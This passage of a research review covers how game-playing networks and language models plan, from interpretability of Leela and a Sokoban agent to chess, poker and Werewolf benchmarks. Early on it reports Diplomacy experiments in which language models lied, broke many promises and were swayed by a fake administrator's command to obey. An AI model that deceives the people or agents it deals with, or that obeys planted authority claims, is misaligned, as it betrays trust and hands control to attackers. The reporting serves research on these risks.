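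These scores can rank models playing one country against weak opponents, but not against people or Cicero, because neither took part. The margins of error overlap for the top several models, and all the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may be much better. Even so, Duffy and colleagues conclude that strategic reasoning emerges from general language training without special design. There is some support for this, since the models played complete games and larger models generally did better, but the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of their orders as invalid.

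Instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Playing as France, one small model won three games out of ten with the basic instructions and nine out of ten with instructions to attack and almost never hold its position. The model could evidently carry out an aggressive strategy but did not adopt one without being told to.

Negotiation is harder still to assess from these games. Without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but with it the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to attack them. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) isolates basic skill at the game more cleanly by having a model play France, without negotiation, against six countries that never move.

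In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues told models to win over six hostile countries, all run by another small model. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than reasoned argument, but a fake administrator's command to obey was among the most effective methods. Such a command exploits a weakness of language models and has little to do with diplomacy.

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models, which on average broke between 35% and 51% of them. The researchers took the pattern of broken promises as a sign that the models understood which promises it would hurt them to keep. But they also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the models most often broke promises of support and joint attack. Support orders are also the orders these models most often get wrong, so some of the apparent betrayals were probably mistakes.

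## What trained networks compute inside

The Diplomacy orders alone couldn't show which broken promises were betrayals and which were mistakes. Similarly, when a chess network finds a winning sacrifice without search, the move alone doesn't show whether the network worked out what would follow or learned thousands of shallow rules, such as favouring any knight move that attacks two pieces at once. To tell these apart, researchers study the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute on the way from a position to a move.

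### Probes, patching, ablation and the logit lens

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations, such as where a piece will move two turns later. A probe can succeed because the activations contain the fact in an easily readable form, or because the probe has learned to compute the fact from other information in them. To help tell these apart, researchers usually train the same probe on a network with random weights and compare the results. Even if the probe does better on the trained network, that doesn't show that the network uses the fact.

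Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information at a particular point inside it to choose a move. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered version in which a different move is best. They then rerun the original, replacing the activations at that point with those from the altered version. If the network's choice changes, it depended on information at that point. Ablation is a less precise test, in which researchers set some activations or connections to zero and see what the network can no longer do.

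The logit lens feeds a middle layer's activations to the network's output stage, skipping the layers in between. This gives the move the network would output if it stopped at that layer.

The chess studies measure most effects in log odds. If a move has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A fall of 1.5 in log odds lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

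### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Erik Jenner and colleagues, applied these tools to Leela's policy network with the tree search switched off. The network treats each square as a token, so every square has its own activations in each of the 15 layers.

In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who looks ahead has to consider the rook move before playing the knight move. The researchers guessed that the network would keep information about a future move on the square where the piece lands, which for the rook is h4.

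The researchers wanted positions in which rules of thumb would fail, so from 900,000 Lichess puzzles they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, did not. For the patching, they altered each position by adding or removing a pawn or by moving one piece. To focus the test on what Leela computes and the smaller network doesn't, they chose alterations that spoiled the winning move in Leela's evaluation but hardly changed the smaller network's output.

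The landing square of the follow-up, the player's next move after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Overwriting its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. The first move's landing square and the altered square were bound to matter, but overwriting the most influential of the other 61 squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

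Attention heads, the components that carry information between squares, provide a second line of evidence. Each head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 pairs of squares. One head in layer 12 often puts its largest weight on the link from the square where the follow-up move lands to the square where the first move lands. This would carry information about the follow-up back to where it can inform the current decision. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

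Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. If the follow-up is a rook move, the rook heads might compute what the rook would attack from its new square. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the type of piece making the follow-up move from carrying information out of its landing square. In 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the follow-up, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

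A probe on Leela identified the destination square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% accuracy on a copy of Leela with random weights.

The patching and ablation results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, because they show that it uses the information as well as storing it. But the choice of puzzles matters a good deal. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before the filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the single weight in layer 12 even mattered less than the other 4,095 combined.

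Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternative lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that question and also studied longer lines. The earlier study had reached the third ply, counting both sides' moves from the current one, and Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh. Probe accuracy dropped with distance and was low at the seventh ply, though still better than on a random network.

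To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This would be expected if the network weighs the two lines partly by what happens later, although the effects were fairly small.

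Cruz also sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and found that the network's computation differed between the groups. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the follow-up landed elsewhere. It also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. These differences look more like a set of specialised routines, each looking a little way ahead, than a general search procedure. Cruz concedes that the results can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

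The results fit the earlier estimate that a network of this depth can't realistically follow every line for four plies. It might still follow one or two promising lines.

### Solutions that late layers drop

The network can look ahead correctly and still not play the move it finds. Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to read moves from each layer of the same Leela network, then had the layers play chess against each other.

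| Move chosen from | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before the first layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Final output | 2268 |

More than half of the total gain comes after layer 11, around the point where information about the follow-up reaches the first move's square. This timing suggests, but doesn't show, that look-ahead causes the gain. The ratings may also understate the middle layers, since the output stage was trained only on the last layer's output.

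In some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output was wrong. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, alongside 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

They then repeated the tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The follow-up's landing square was again unusually important. A probe identified the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the single weight in layer 12 mattered more than all the head's other weights. So the look-ahead was still working, and something later in the network overrode it.

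The likely cause is a learned preference for safe play. The right move led to a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written scoring terms from an old version of Stockfish to measure how the moves favoured by each layer would affect king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers favoured safer ones.

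To test the explanation, they used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the network's activations to shift its preferences in a chosen direction. In layer 13, they made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

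This supports the explanation but doesn't fully establish it. With steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had got right before, so steering did more than recover solutions the network had already found. Bold moves are correct far more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions, so a network that played more boldly would solve more puzzles for that reason alone. Some caution probably helps in real games. The copy of Leela's network that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles became a weaker player.

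Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the network had learned the wrong moves from the tree search it was trained to imitate. They ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the right moves, but they most likely never came up. The network applied a rule that worked in the games it saw to positions where the rule fails, much as KataGo's method for judging whether stones were safe failed on rings.

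The full program solves these puzzles if it searches enough during play. It needs more search because of the last layer, whose output at first steers it away from the right move. In puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer reduces the amount of search needed.

### Planning in Sokoban

Leela's network learned from moves that a tree search had chosen, so it may have learned to look ahead from that search. DRC, a Sokoban network built by Guez and colleagues, avoids this ambiguity because its training involved no search. It learned by trial and error, with a reward for finishing a level, smaller rewards for pushing boxes onto targets, and a small penalty for every step. It had no simulator of the game in which to try moves.

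DRC has three layers, each with a memory arranged as a grid matching the board. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and its memory carries over from one move to the next. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) classifies it as an implicit planner, meaning it behaves like a planner but has no planning algorithm or learned model of the game.

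Bush and colleagues wanted evidence from inside the network. They call an agent a planner if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions) and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence what it does. This is close to the definition of planning used here, except that it doesn't explicitly require the agent to compare plans.

To find plans, Bush and colleagues trained two probes. For each square, one predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. The other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that a layer stored for that square. Both did far better than probes given the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

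They tested the third criterion by changing the plans. They built two sets of 200 levels, one for the agent's route and one for a box's route. Each level had a short route and a long one, and the agent normally chose the short one. They altered the activations so that the probe would output "never" along the short route and point towards the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the first set and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of the second. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively.

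The evidence for the second criterion, that the agent evaluates its plans, is weaker. It is mainly examples in which the arrows first trace an obvious route that won't work, then shift to a longer one that does. These examples are persuasive, but a network that gradually corrects a rough first guess could produce them too.

The agent's plans improve with extra time. When Bush and colleagues held it still for five steps before its first move, the plan decoded from its activations matched its later actions more and more closely. During training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the same time as plans appeared in its activations. Extra time would not obviously help an agent that only followed fixed rules mapping each position to a move.

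Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the agent had learned to use extra steps to plan. Early in a level it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plan improves about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers made it wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. Waiting also raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%, partly because it stopped blocking other boxes by pushing the first one onto a target too soon.

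A probe could predict most box moves 50 steps in advance. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not find several plans in the activations at the same time, or scores the network might use to choose between plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best.

### How the network builds a route

A later study by Taufeeque and colleagues partly changes that conclusion, finding that the plan is visible without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square, and many of them correspond to a direction. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. 59 of the channels store parts of the agent's or the boxes' routes.

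The DRC network starts a route at both ends, with short segments next to the boxes and the targets. On each pass, its weights extend the segments by about one square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Bush and colleagues had noticed the same pattern and compared it to bidirectional search, a standard method for finding routes. The network extends many segments in parallel, whereas a textbook program would usually extend one at a time.

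When a segment of a route runs into a wall, the network puts a negative number there. The weights that extend routes also carry this number back and erase the segment, so another route can form. If two routes for the same box compete, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left. In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections through which the routes compete, and both stayed active.

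The network holds competing routes, at least briefly, and chooses between them. It tends to choose shorter routes because their two ends meet first, apparently not because it calculates how good each route is. Whether this counts as comparing consequences depends partly on the definition. The weights encode one consequence of each push, where the box ends up, and the process rejects routes that can't work. That seems enough to call it planning, though of a simpler kind than a tree search that scores every line of play.

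This explanation is more convincing than most accounts of what a network does because the researchers could test its predictions. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues also made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, which let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

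The earlier study's probe had picked up channels that only correlate with the plan, as well as those that contain it, which is a reason for caution about probes. Intervening directly on the channels changed the agent's route as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% when using the probe.

### Whether repeated computation is a designed aid

DRC learned Sokoban faster than several systems with dedicated planning modules. One was MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game and uses it for tree search. According to *Thinker* (2023), DRC solved 80% of levels after 20 million steps of play, while MuZero and the other earlier methods in the comparison solved at most 21%. After 50 million steps, the figures were 93% and at most 45%. These results are from early in training, so MuZero might have caught up later.

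*Thinker* also describes a system that did slightly better than DRC, with 88% and 95%. The system uses a learned model of the game to simulate a fixed number of moves before each real one, and it learns which moves to simulate. Its higher scores suggest that a planning module can still speed up learning, particularly if the system learns how to use it.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. They concluded that planning helps these agents most during learning, and found that planning alone was not enough for strong performance in new situations.

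*Thinker* suggests that DRC did so well because its design happens to suit Sokoban. Someone who thinks built-in structure is necessary could therefore argue that DRC's repeated passes amount to a planning module, since a search also repeats the same operation.

Repetition seems to help a network learn to plan early, but a network can manage without it. Guez and colleagues built a version of the DRC network with nine different layers and a single pass before each move. It learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94% of harder levels, compared with 91.5% for the original. A version that repeated one layer nine times did worse. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in DRC agents without the repeated passes, and in a network with no memory.

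The grid-shaped memory is harder to dismiss. When Guez and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary memory that has no layout, the network solved only 74% of levels after a billion steps, compared with 99% for the original. In Sokoban, a push moves a box to a neighbouring square, and DRC's layers combine information from neighbouring squares. This makes it easy to learn that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right.

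*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's project page, counts something as an explicit world model only if designers introduced it to approximate how an environment changes. This includes networks structured like a planning algorithm. DRC has no explicit world model under this definition, since its memory layers come from a design for forecasting rain. Those layers are also not a dedicated module in the sense used here, but they give the network an advantage in Sokoban that it wouldn't have in a game without a grid.

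A dedicated search module still helps. On the hardest levels, the nine-layer version solved 80% in under 48 minutes of computing. A tree search guided by a much smaller DRC network solved 94%, but took ten hours.

### How much of the skill this explains

Together, these studies refute the claim that networks can only store patterns and rules of thumb, but they don't establish how much of a network's strength comes from planning. In Sokoban, most of it probably does, judging by what happened when Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored routes. In chess it's unclear, because Jenner and colleagues chose positions likely to need look-ahead and leave open how often the network uses it elsewhere. Many positions in a chess game are quiet, and general judgement may be enough for those.

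Failing to find planning in a network wouldn't be conclusive either, because probes detect only what researchers think to look for, and only in a form that a simple model can read. For example, the first study by Taufeeque and colleagues found no competition between plans, but their second found the connections that produce this competition.

There is little evidence that either network learned a skill that carries over to other games. DRC's route-building works on larger boards than it trained on, but its weights encode how boxes move, and Leela's heads encode how knights, bishops and rooks move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. This suggests that the design can learn to plan in more than one game, but not that a network trained on one game can plan in another. The researchers say it is still an open question whether a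 generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

There is even less evidence on reasoning about other players. Sokoban has no opponent. In chess, the opponent's reply is essential to any line, yet patching its landing square had little effect unless another important move landed there too. Cruz could decode the reply from the activations with probes, so the network does represent it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may matter so little because it was usually obvious in their puzzles. If that's right, the network may only need to predict the natural recapture, which takes little reasoning about the opponent's goals.

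## Language models on familiar games

Leela's network and DRC each trained on a single game. General language models such as GPT and Gemini train on all kinds of text and have no built-in tree search or equilibrium solver. Having one play chess without tools is therefore a fairly direct test of whether a general network can learn strategic reasoning. The test is imperfect because the training text includes millions of recorded chess games and much writing about chess and poker. Developers also rarely disclose all their training data, so some of a model's skill may come from games that engines played.

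### From continuing a game to reasoning about it

The first language model to play chess surprisingly well was GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in 2023. In informal tests, it played at a rating of about 1750 when given a game record to continue. It wrote only the next move, without writing out any reasoning. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* distinguishes this direct prediction from reasoning in words. The paper reports that, as of April 2026, no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words, and it rates OpenAI's o3, which won a 2025 exhibition, as the best of those that tried.

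*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 chess games. None beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates amateurs rated about 1100, and some lost to a player that chose its moves at random.

That result was soon out of date. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues estimated Lichess ratings of 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 1822 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. All three wrote long chains of thought before each move. These are strong amateur ratings, but the median FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster, has a Lichess rating of 2470 and should score about 82% against Gemini. Each model played only 32 games, partly because a game with Sol often cost more than $15, so the ratings could easily be off by 100 points.

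Bhaskar and colleagues also asked the models to predict how play would continue. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, Gemini's first move was sound 82.5% of the time, and its whole predicted line was free of mistakes 66.9% of the time. When the first move was sound, the rest of the line was also free of mistakes about four times in five. A model that only recognised good-looking moves would probably do worse, although the replies in a puzzle are often forced and therefore easy to predict.

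Newer models are stronger still. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 language models on ten games, including chess, draughts, poker and bargaining. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, compared with 228 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 222 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its expected score against Gemini 3.1 Pro is about 76%. But these ratings come only from games between language models and combine very different games, so they can't be converted into a human chess rating.

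Some of the differences between models may come from how much reasoning they write. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings. Opus 5 beat Sol at every board game except chess, and wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn. Sol won at poker and bargaining, where it wrote about twice as much as Opus 5. This is only one pair of models, but it fits the theory that written reasoning makes up for the limited number of steps a model can compute in a single pass.

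### What the Game Arena ratings measure

Plomecka and colleagues used Game Arena, a public platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google company that hosts machine-learning competitions. An earlier study of the platform, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), tested leading models from February 2026 on chess, poker and the party game Werewolf.

In chess, each model received the current position and all the moves so far, but not a list of legal moves. If it gave an illegal move, the harness prompted it to try again without explaining the problem, and a fourth failure in the same turn lost the game. Each pair of models played 40 games. The weakest model's rating is set at 0, so these ratings also can't be compared with human ratings.

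Each pair of models played 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. They played every sequence of hands twice, with the cards swapped the second time, which removes much of the luck. Results are given in big blinds won per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
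| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |

Memorised openings don't explain the chess results. Stockfish's evaluations of the models were about level after the opening and differed more in the middle of the game. The ranking also stayed much the same when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues started games from 20 different openings. The weaker models made more illegal moves as games went on.

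Skill at chess is a weak predictor of skill at poker. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Nine models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but a single underlying strategic ability should produce a much higher one. Plomecka and colleagues assume such an ability when they combine ten games into one rating, and they list this as a limitation.

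The poker figures show how much a model won from this particular group, not how close it came to an equilibrium. Libratus beat top professionals by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands, so GPT-5.2's 46.6 mainly suggests that its opponents were weak. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but won enough from the weakest to finish third. The harness made opponents easier to model by revealing both players' cards after every hand and keeping up to 100 hands of history in view. The instructions were to play close to an equilibrium and depart from it only to exploit an opponent, so the results partly measure how well each model could follow that advice.

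In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. The village side includes a seer, who can learn other players' roles, and a doctor, who can protect someone each night. Some roles win more often than others regardless of who plays them, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated each model's contribution in each role from about 31,500 games. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest and did well on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a liability as the seer, who has to share what they know without attracting suspicion.

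Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that the Gemini models noticed when players' votes contradicted their public claims and used these contradictions to win over teammates. This fits the report's definition of reasoning about other players, though the examples come from Google, whose models were leading. Ratings in this kind of game can also mislead. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analysed a competition with 944 submitted agents and found that rankings in a similar game, Secret Mafia, partly reflected which agents had survived their opponents' errors. Game Arena reduces this problem by having a model that keeps giving unreadable answers forfeit its turn rather than the game.

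### Kambhampati's case for an external planner

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, argued with colleagues in 2024 that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves. They argued that a language model can suggest a plan that looks right because it resembles plans in the training text, but that it can't check whether the plan is valid because it does the same amount of computation for each word however hard the problem is. When Kambhampati's group renamed the objects and actions in simple block-stacking problems, which leaves the logic unchanged, the success rate of the models they tested fell sharply. The group recommends having the language model propose plans while a separate program, with an exact model of the problem, checks them and sends back the errors.

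A rating of 2201 and predicted lines that are usually sound suggest that language models can do at least some planning. The argument that fixed computation limits them is also weaker now that they can write a longer chain of thought for a harder position.

The recommendation has held up better. Game Arena's chess harness already follows it to a small extent: a program with exact knowledge of the rules rejects illegal moves and prompts the model for another. Adding a full planner helps much more. Stockfish would easily beat every language model mentioned here, and in Connect Four a tree search beat the language model that had written its simulator. *MINDGAMES* also reports that the best agents in its competition relied on explicit structure around the model, although that competition took place in 2025.

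A language model can also easily appear to plan in chess, because it can recall so much about the game. Kambhampati's renaming test is designed to remove that advantage, but these chess ratings do not control for it.

### Where Queen's skill comes from

Queen, the grandmaster-level chess model that Bhaskar and colleagues built, contains a chess network, so its performance is not strong evidence that language models can learn chess strategy without dedicated modules. It has only about 4 billion parameters and uses no tree search during play, yet it beats far larger language models.

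Leela's BT5 network processes the position, and SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model, writes an explanation and a move. Cross-attention layers connect the two, so the language model can use Leela's activations for each square as it writes. Bhaskar and colleagues placed one of these layers before every second layer of the language model, so its early layers draw on Leela's early layers and its later layers draw on Leela's later ones.

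At first the language model can't interpret Leela's activations, so Bhaskar and colleagues trained the connecting layers on questions that a program could answer exactly. These progressed from which pieces stand on a given line to what would attack a given square after up to eight moves. The model answered 96% of the hardest type correctly. It then learned to write explanations from about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought it to a rating of 1782.

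The remaining gain came from search distillation, which resembles AlphaZero's training loop but uses written explanations. The model suggests three moves in a position, then writes an explanation of each position they lead to. Another language model combines these into a new explanation of the original position. Stockfish compares the new line of play with the old one, and the explanations that pass this check become training data. After seven rounds, Queen's rating had risen by 915 points to 2697, though it dropped once during the process.

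Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the rating falls to 514 when Leela's network is removed. That figure is in Bhaskar and colleagues' paper, but comparing it with 2697 is misleading. They ran this test before search distillation, so the right comparison is with 1782. The 514 also seems to be a floor, since they give the same rating to another model that lost all 32 of its games.

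A version that kept Leela's network but skipped the question training also got 514. On tactical puzzles, the version with both parts found a sound first move 73.9% of the time, compared with 9.7% without Leela and 1.3% without the question training. The near-superhuman chess network therefore did not help the language model until the model had learned to read the network's activations.

Most of Queen's skill probably comes from Leela. Novaknown gives the Leela network's rating as 2987, so Queen loses 290 points between Leela's activations and its written move. Bhaskar and colleagues argue that Queen doesn't simply copy Leela, because it chose a different move in 53.8% of 1,000 test positions. But they had selected positions with at least five almost equally good moves, where a different choice would hardly weaken its play. Running all seven rounds of search distillation without Leela would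 be a better test, but they avoided this because generating the data is expensive.

### Search outside the model and inside it

Queen learns from search but doesn't search during play. In 2025, John Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of adding search to a language model's play. They first trained the model on board games until it could reliably predict the result of a move and evaluate the position. In external search, an ordinary MCTS program chose which lines to explore and used the model to predict and evaluate the positions. In internal search, the model learned to write out a small search tree as text before choosing a move. Both methods made the model considerably stronger, and the best version played chess at grandmaster level.

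External search uses a dedicated module during play, although the language model replaces the usual game simulator. Internal search needs a module only during training, to produce example search trees. The trained network then carries out the whole search as a chain of thought. This is good evidence that a network can learn a search procedure as well as its results, but people chose the procedure and showed the network how to follow it.

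An external search program keeps every branch in memory and can search for as long as needed. A model that writes its own search tree has to use tokens on every position, and a mistake about one piece can make the rest of its analysis wrong. But written search doesn't need a programmer to decide in advance that the problem has the form of a game tree.

### Training language models on games

A stricter test would reward a general language model for playing well without showing it any search. Hwang and colleagues came close to this in 2025 by training language models with reinforcement learning on chess positions, with a separate chess network scoring each move. The models improved but levelled off far below expert strength. Hwang and colleagues thought rewards alone could not make up for the models' poor initial understanding of chess. Queen's results fit this explanation, since Queen could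 not play until it had trained for thousands of steps on basic questions about the board.

Much of a language model's early gain from training on a game can come from learning to follow the rules. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a simple board game for which a program can calculate the best moves exactly. The untrained model forfeited 121 of its 160 games by giving illegal or unreadable moves. The trained model never forfeited in 154 games and chose an optimal move 77% of the time, but it still lost 84 games to stronger models.

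SPIRAL, another 2025 project, trained language models through self-play. Two copies of a model played simple games against each other, such as Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, and learned from wins and losses. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the mathematics scores of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by nearly 9 percentage points. A stronger model trained in the same framework gained about 2 points.

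The obvious explanation is that the model learned habits useful in both subjects, such as working through cases. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) provide a check on this in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They trained search programs on four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, then turned the programs' records into text describing the chosen move, an alternative and a likely reply. During training, the language model wrote its own answers, and a fixed copy of it that was also given the search record scored each word. As a control, they repeated the training with moves from a simple rule-based player that didn't search.

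They then tested the models on 15 board games left out of training and on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Wins at new games: before / rule-based / search | Mathematics: before / rule-based / search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15% / 35% / 45% | 24.1 / 33.9 / 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 45% / 45% / 55% | 48.3 / 51.0 / 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 53.7% / 55.8% / 62.7% | 74.9 / 74.9 / 75.0 |
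| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% / 50% / 50% | 19.5 / 19.3 / 19.2 |

Training on search records improved play at new games for all four models, by 5 to 30 percentage points. The transfer to mathematics is much weaker than it appears from the first row. Qwen3-4B-Base has no training in following instructions, and nearly four-fifths of its gain in mathematics also appeared in the control, which used no search. Much of that gain may therefore come from practice at finishing a problem and giving an answer in the required form. The other models gained about 3 points or nothing in mathematics. SPIRAL's largest gain also came from Qwen3-4B-Base, so part of it may have the same cause.

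The evidence on new games is better but rather limited. Most of the win rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each comes from about 20 games. Training on varied rules seemed to help. When Molfetta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 50 sets of rules, made by altering five basic games, it scored a little higher on both the new games and mathematics.

None of this training deals specifically with other players. Standard methods improve each player as though the opponent will stay the same. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, add a term that estimates how a change in one player's behaviour will alter what the other learns next, and how that will affect the first player. This term is a dedicated module in the training process. They trained models on two word games. In one, a speaker helps a listener identify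 an object in as few clues as possible. In the other, an attacker tries to trick a defender into saying a secret word. They report that this training carried over to other multi-player games substantially better than standard methods did.

### From observations to beliefs to actions

A model can lose a game with hidden information because it misjudges what the opponent is hiding, or because it judges correctly but acts badly. In May 2026, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu tried to separate these failures in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, which tested three open-weight models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The models played repeated games with a small payoff table, a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards, and The Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word.

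Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to read hidden facts from the models' activations, such as an opponent's card or how often an opponent chooses each action. They also asked the models the same questions in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tests. The exception was guessing the secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder way of reading the activations.

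To check that the probes weren't computing the answers themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained equally simple predictors on the information in the prompt. These predictors came close to the probes only in predicting how often an opponent chose each action, which mostly requires counting. They were near chance at predicting an equilibrium or the opponent's type. So the models compute facts about other players that the prompt doesn't state, and their activations contain information that is missing from their answers.

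These internal beliefs became less accurate when an inference took several steps. They also depended too heavily on the first and latest rounds, and drifted further from correct probability updates as play went on.

The models also made poor use of the beliefs that the probes found. Choosing the best action given those beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the activations to change a belief, the model's choice of action changed only slightly. Putting the beliefs into the prompt influenced the choice more but didn't consistently raise payoffs. The models' preference for certain action letters was part of the problem.

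The prompt for the payoff-table games limited replies to a single letter, so the model could not write out a comparison first. A chain of thought might close some of the gap, and so could a few lines of code that calculate the best response. A small dedicated module would therefore help these models most after they have worked out what the other player is likely to do.

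## Tests on games the system has never seen

A language model's chess rating doesn't show how much the model relies on games it has read. An unpublished game gives the model nothing specific to recall, but it can still use general knowledge, such as that walls block movement or that a player who bets heavily often holds good cards. A fair test should allow this, because general knowledge carries over from one game to the next.

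### Keeping a game new

The simplest way to test a system on games it has never seen is to keep the games secret. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small video games, only 25 of which are public. Lukas Donkers of ARC Prize explains in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that AI companies could train their models on the other games if those leaked.

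Keeping test games secret helps little if they closely resemble the public ones, because developers can generate millions of similar tasks and train on those. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour numbering in its written reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. It also checked whether any program that solved two games was at most half as long as their two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

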